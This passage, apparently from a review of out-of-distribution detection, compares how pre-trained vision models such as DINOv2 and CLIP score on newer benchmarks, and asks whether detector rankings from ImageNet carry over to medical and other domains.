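Another group at the Politecnico di Torino built a benchmark because large pre-trained models already scored close to the maximum on older ones. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, used datasets of textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects, and randomly split the classes of each into ID and OOD halves. In a second set of tests, the reference images of the ID classes differ in style from the test images, so the references might be photographs and the test images clip art. The ID and OOD test images always share a style.

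Without fine-tuning, the best model pre-trained on ImageNet-1K was DINO, with a mean AUROC of 73.0% when all the images shared a style. DINOv2, a larger self-supervised model trained on 142 million images, reached 79.8% when the detector measured the distance to the nearest ID image and 79.0% when it measured the distance to the nearest class mean. Scale alone was not enough to improve detection, since a large ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k labels reached only 70.7%.

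The scoring rule mattered more with weaker features. For a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-1K labels, scaling the feature vectors to length one raised AUROC from 63.2% to 70.5%. Barkley and colleagues likewise found that the choice of detector mattered less as the features improved.

The best model changed when the reference images came from other styles. DINOv2 reached 72.2% with reference images in five other styles, while CLIP with MCM reached 81.7%. MCM uses no reference images, so their style doesn't affect its score. But MCM did poorly on textures, aerial photographs and car models, whose names CLIP matches less well to images.

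The old and new tests also lead to different advice about whether to fine-tune. On Huang and Li's four OOD sets, frozen DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best fine-tuned version. On the new benchmark, when the images shared a style, fine-tuning raised DINOv2's AUROC from 79.8% to 88.6%.

The older result is also hard to interpret because the four OOD test sets contain in-distribution examples. The frozen model's mean FPR95 on these sets is 31.6%, but even a perfect detector might score that high or higher.

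Cappio Borlino and colleagues also averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. With reference images in five other styles, averaging raised DINOv2's AUROC from 74.8% to 78.6%, and it helped slightly when the style stayed the same. It made smaller models worse. The benchmark covers more kinds of image than ImageNet, but a random half of the classes only roughly imitates what a deployed system would meet.

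### Which gains carry over?

This evidence suggests that better pre-trained features help well beyond ImageNet, provided they suit the images. ImageNet pre-training greatly improved detection on tissue slides, and DINOv2 outperformed DINO on textures, aerial photographs and cars. But CLIP's general training helped little with satellite images, and some specialised medical models failed to flag ordinary photographs as out-of-distribution.

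Scoring rules for OOD detection ranked differently on surgical images, brain scans and camera-trap pictures than they did on ImageNet. This is a reason to doubt that gains of a few points on ImageNet, which researchers have often presented as progress in OOD detection, reflect a general improvement. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, also found that the choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of method.

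Some differences between scores seem to hold across tests. MSP detected errors on tissue slides and scenes better than the maximum logit did, as in FD-Shifts. The maximum logit was better at detecting new tissue classes and unrelated ImageNet objects, but not on *OpenMIBOOD*'s near-OOD sets.

The two readings are compatible, but the evidence for both is incomplete. *OpenMIBOOD* used no transformers. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues ran the same detectors with ImageNet as the ID data, so their results can't be used to calculate how closely detector rankings on standard and medical benchmarks correlate for transformers. CLINC150 can't serve as field data for text, because its requests did not come from users of a deployed assistant.
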